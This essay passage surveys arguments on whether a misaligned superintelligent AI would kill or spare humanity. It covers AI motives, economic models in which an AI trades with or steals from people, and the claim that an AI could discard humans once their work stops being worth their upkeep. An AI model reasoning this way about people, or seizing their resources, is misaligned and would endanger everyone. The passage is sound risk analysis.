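Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI might keep people alive, but they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone (*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, in the online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Their main reasons are about motive. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the companion, they accept that people care slightly about all sorts of odd things but doubt that AIs will pick up preferences so easily. They add that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. An AI might care about something that resembles people and satisfy that preference better without them.

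Christiano thinks this is far too confident. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make it nearly certain that an AI did not care at all about the civilization that created it. He thinks the chance that it cares could be as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10. Studying how hard people are to target cannot settle this disagreement, and experiments on current models cannot show what a far more capable model would want after it had won.

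An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive because they are useful. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI that can trade with people or steal from them. The AI trades if people can credibly punish it for stealing. If people can't punish it but can move between rival AIs, each AI has a reason to take only part of what they make, because they would otherwise leave. People do worse as they lose each of these protections.

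The protections also work only while people make something the AI wants. The economic principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky replies that this assumes both parties continue to exist, and doesn't guarantee that a party's work is worth the resources needed to keep that party alive. Owners sent many horses to slaughter after cars and tractors arrived, because the horses' work was no longer worth the hay. An AI could likewise decide that it had a better use for the sunlight and land that people depend on.

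*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (November 2026) applies bargaining theory to the hope that people and AI will remain partners. One version of this hope is that AI will keep needing something people supply, so people will keep their bargaining power. Another is that people will stay in control however capable AI becomes. The paper's title indicates that such a partnership would be unlikely to last if AI became much more capable than people.

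People's usefulness would therefore protect them best from a weak AI, while the AI's concern for them would matter most if it were very strong. An AI between these extremes has replaced human workers but still finds people dangerous. How long that stage lasts depends partly on whether robots that can run an economy arrive before the ability to control billions of people without killing them. If the robots come first, the AI could lose its practical reason to spare people before it could safely do so.
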